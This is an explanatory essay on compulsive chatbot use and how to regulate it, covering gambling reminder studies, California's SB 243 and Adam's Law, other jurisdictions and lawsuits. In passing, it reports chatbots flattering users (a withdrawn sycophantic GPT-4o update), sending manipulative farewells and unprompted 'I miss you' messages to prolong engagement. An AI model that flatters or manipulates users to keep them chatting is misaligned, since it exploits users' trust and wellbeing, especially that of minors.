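Gambling research suggests that better wording can make reminders more effective, but that most long sessions will still continue. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths tested messages that appeared after 1,000 slot-machine plays in a row on a real gambling website. In their 2015 results, 0.67 per cent of these sessions ended when players saw a simple message. The figure rose to 1.39 per cent when the message added that few people play for so long and that the chance of winning does not increase with time.

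Voluntary limits can also fail to reduce gambling losses. In a 2019 trial, Ivanova and colleagues prompted some Finnish online gamblers to set a deposit limit. Prompted gamblers were much more likely to set one than unprompted gamblers, but lost about as much. A limit does little if it is higher than what the person would have spent anyway.

Firm restrictions have a better but still mixed record. In the Australian venues described earlier, a cap on bets reduced losses, but slightly slower machines made no clear difference. A chatbot that lets users close a reminder and keep chatting is more like the gambling website than the capped machine.

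Researchers have tested farewells and warmth with actual chatbots, but no published trial seems to have tested break reminders or time limits among people who want to use a chatbot less.

### What companies have changed

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss the reminders, so the gambling results suggest that the effect will be small.

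Character.AI went much further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after a few weeks of limiting them to two hours a day or less. A ban removes every kind of reward at once, so it can't show which one mattered. It could also cause the kind of distress that followed the changes to Replika and GPT-4o.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It also said that an updated model gave about 80 per cent fewer replies that broke the company's guidelines on emotional reliance, but it did not report whether users became less dependent.

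After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Suppose that users rate a flattering reply 4.5 out of 5 at once but 3 a month later, and a franker reply 4 at once and 4.2 later. If w is the weight that training gives to the later rating, the franker reply wins when

4(1 − w) + 4.2w > 4.5(1 − w) + 3w

This holds when w, the weight on later ratings, is above about 0.29. Training only on immediate ratings (w = 0) would therefore favour flattery, and giving later ratings a moderate weight would reverse that.

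Later ratings are hard to use. A user who has exchanged hundreds of messages in a month can't say which of them helped. Someone attached to a chatbot may rate it highly because of that attachment, so using long-term ratings could reward the dependence they are meant to prevent.

### The clause that California removed

California came close to regulating unpredictable rewards directly. Early in 2025, state senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. According to an analysis for lawmakers, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), the bill's first requirement was that operators take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging people to use it more.

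The quoted words closely match variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) describes the clause as a rule against rewards on a "variable reinforcement schedule".

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause on unpredictable rewards and said that such rewards can lead to compulsive use. Common Sense Media also supported the bill, but in its letter it blamed "constant availability, undivided attention" and an echo chamber of the user's own beliefs. Those rewards are reliable, so the clause's wording on unpredictability would not have covered them.

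The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the clause as a restriction on speech. It also doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify preventing all users, including adults, from using chatbots that work this way. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the trade association TechNet and its allies opposed the bill because of its broad definition of a companion chatbot, the notices, the audits and the right of individuals to sue, but did not single out the reward clause.

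The reward clause was still in the bill in mid-July 2025 but was gone by the 4 September version. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) notes that Assembly amendments had greatly narrowed the bill, but does not explain why this clause was removed. It still reprints the EFF's objection to the clause. One supporter, the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew its support over the September amendments. Its letter, quoted in California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), listed weaker protections, new exemptions, the loss of outside audits and a delay in reporting. It did not mention the reward clause, so even committed supporters may not have considered it central.

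Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

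The break reminder is the only part of the law aimed at heavy use, and it would seldom appear. The Assembly's privacy committee cited an estimate that the average Character.AI user spent about two hours a day on the app. Even someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would finish about an hour before the first reminder.

### Applying the clause to a chatbot

The removed clause would have been difficult to apply because the bill did not define a reward. On a narrow reading, rewards are things the app hands out, such as cards, virtual currency or unlocked pictures. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025) gives similar examples, including special messages, storylines and rare responses that users can unlock. Under that reading, the clause would have covered Linky's random card draws but not scheduled daily rewards or ordinary conversation.

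The Assembly's privacy committee read the rule more broadly, treating unprompted messages such as "I miss you" as emotional cues sent at unpredictable intervals. A company could comply by not sending such messages, or perhaps by sending them at a predictable time, such as noon every day, though that would be no less manipulative.

On the broadest reading, any reply that a user enjoys is a reward, and every chatbot would break the rule. The user in the earlier example is satisfied with 30 per cent of replies, so the next satisfying reply comes on the first try 30 per cent of the time, on the second 21 per cent and on the third about 15 per cent. The number of actions before a reward is therefore inconsistent. Removing the randomness from the software would not solve this, because the answers to new questions would still surprise the user.

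An operator could make rewards perfectly consistent only by pleasing users every time or never pleasing them. Pleasing them every time would come close to the constant approval that worries critics of sycophancy. The second half of the clause, on encouraging more use, might have prevented this. But a better chatbot also encourages more use, so it would have been hard to tell a forbidden improvement from an ordinary one. The words "reasonable steps" would have given courts some room to avoid such results.

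An operator could have broken the clause by failing to take reasonable steps, even if it never meant to create a habit and the pattern of rewards was an accident of training. A person suing would still have needed to show that the violation caused a real injury. The Assembly's judiciary committee gave a worsened mental illness as an example. Under the reward clause, the person would have had to show that unpredictable rewards caused the harm, rather than the chatbot's warmth or an illness that was already developing, and no study so far could have provided that evidence.

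Requiring proof of intent would have protected companies from liability for ordinary variation, but it would also have missed most of the problem. Few companies write down that they want to bring users back, as Meta did in its training guidelines, and sycophancy can arise without anyone planning it. Lawmakers could avoid both difficulties with a narrower rule that forbids companion apps to sell random draws or give them out in return for more chatting. A regulator can check for such draws by inspecting the app, without judging which replies a user found rewarding.

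### California's later law for children

Padilla's next chatbot bill, SB 300, did not restore the clause. It would have strengthened the rules on sexual material for minors (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300*, 2026). The Senate passed it 38–0 in January 2026, but the Assembly set it aside on 30 August without a final vote (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026).

A broader bill, SB 1119, became law instead. Newsom had vetoed a stricter proposal in 2025 because he feared it could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after child-safety groups and others objected. SB 1119 built on that measure (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025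 after using ChatGPT.

The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains many of the design changes in the table above. From July 2027, companion chatbots that admit under-18s must by default:

- send no push notifications;
- end a continuous session after one hour;
- allow no more than two hours a day;
- not carry memories from one conversation into later ones.

Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, simulating romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance or praising a child excessively. The chatbot also may not ask for gifts or purchases as a way to keep the relationship going. The law deals mainly with reliable comfort, prompts to return and endless conversations, and does not mention unpredictable rewards.

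The two-hour daily limit is strict compared with the heaviest use. The teenager who reported 89 hours of screen time in a week could spend at most 14 hours a week on one company's companion chatbots. But the limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who used three companies' apps could still chat for six hours a day.

A June 2026 draft of the bill defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Proof of either purpose or effect would have been enough, but it would have required evidence about engagement. The final law instead forbids praise that is "disproportionate to the context". A court can judge that from the conversation alone, though people will disagree about how much praise is disproportionate. Intent now mainly affects the size of the penalty, which is up to $5,000 per affected child for a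 negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

The law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect in January, but the replacement rules start in July, so minors appear to lose those protections for the first half of 2027. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably include most makers of companion apps, don't need an outside audit until 2032.

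### Other states and countries

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine start in 2027. They mostly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), New York's first law, unlike California's SB 243, requires companies to remind adults as well as minors that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Many users who are attached to a companion already know that it is not human.

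New York went further on 28 October 2026, when it enacted a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's attorney general can seek damages or ask a court to shut a chatbot down.

The effect of such laws depends partly on which products they cover. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would exclude ChatGPT, even though people formed some of the strongest attachments on record to its GPT-4o model.

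China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, including for adults. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. This exit rule addresses the manipulative farewells described earlier more directly than any of the California bills did for adults.

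The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, so a regulator need not prove intent. But the harm must be significant, and a chatbot message that keeps someone talking for another minute would hardly qualify. The EU has acted more directly against social media. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, broke the Digital Services Act.

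California has taken a similar approach. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Newsom signed a law requiring social-media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. These rules target the lack of a stopping point, which a regulator can identify without knowing how rewarding each video is.

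### Lawsuits over addictive design

Courts can also put pressure on designers. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. Later that year the law firm ZwillGen put the value of a child-safety deal by Meta at $17 billion in a headline (*Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law*, 2026).

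These outcomes give companies a strong reason to change their products, but they are weak evidence about the psychology of compulsive use. A jury decides whether a company acted carelessly and contributed to one person's harm. It doesn't have to determine whether unpredictable likes, endless video or something else caused that harm, and a company may settle just to avoid more trials.

Levy reports that eight states brought similar litigation against OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer-protection laws. The litigation could force OpenAI to disclose internal records on how it measures engagement, which researchers have had no way to obtain.

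### Free speech, paternalism and weak evidence

In the United States, the free-speech objection to a rule depends heavily on how lawmakers word it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 243, courts presume that a rule based on a message's content is unconstitutional, and to survive it must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose. Rules that apply regardless of content face an easier test.

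The EFF argued that the reward clause would face the stricter test. That seems right for the clause's second half, because a court would have to read a message to decide whether it encouraged more use. A ban on selling random draws has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, because it would apply regardless of what the cards showed. Similarly, Adam's Law's limits on session length look more likely to survive than its rule on flattery. Parsons expects legal challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws. She also explains that large companies may support regulation, as OpenAI did with Adam's Law, because a company that pays for safeguards wants its competitors to have to pay for them too.

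The second objection is that such rules are paternalistic. Many adults enjoy companion chatbots without harm, and a compulsory limit would restrict them for the sake of a minority. Newsom made a related argument in his 2025 veto, saying that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and that a ban would prevent them from doing so.

Limits that people choose for themselves largely answer this objection. The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that many people want such limits, and chatbots could offer adults the same option without imposing it. Adam's Law is more paternalistic than it first appears, because an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone. Adults on such a service could not lift the two-hour limit until the operator knew they were not children.

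The objection about weak evidence is strongest against the reward clause. The pediatricians said that other digital products had long used variable rewards to increase engagement, often at the expense of mental health. But nobody has shown that such rewards make chatbot use compulsive. The case for some other measures is stronger. De Freitas and colleagues showed in an experiment that manipulative farewell messages delay people's exit, and removing these messages takes nothing useful away from users. Turning off notifications by default also inconveniences users little, because anyone who wants them can turn them on again.

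Lawmakers could also improve the evidence by requiring companies to test whether their safeguards reduce compulsive use. From 2028, Adam's Law requires operators to check every two years that children and parents can find and use the safety features, but not that the features work. Researchers could still test the default limits by comparing users just under 18 with users who have just turned 18. The two groups differ little otherwise, but only the younger one will have the limits by default. If the limits work, fewer 17-year-olds than 18-year-olds should report that they have tried and failed to cut down.
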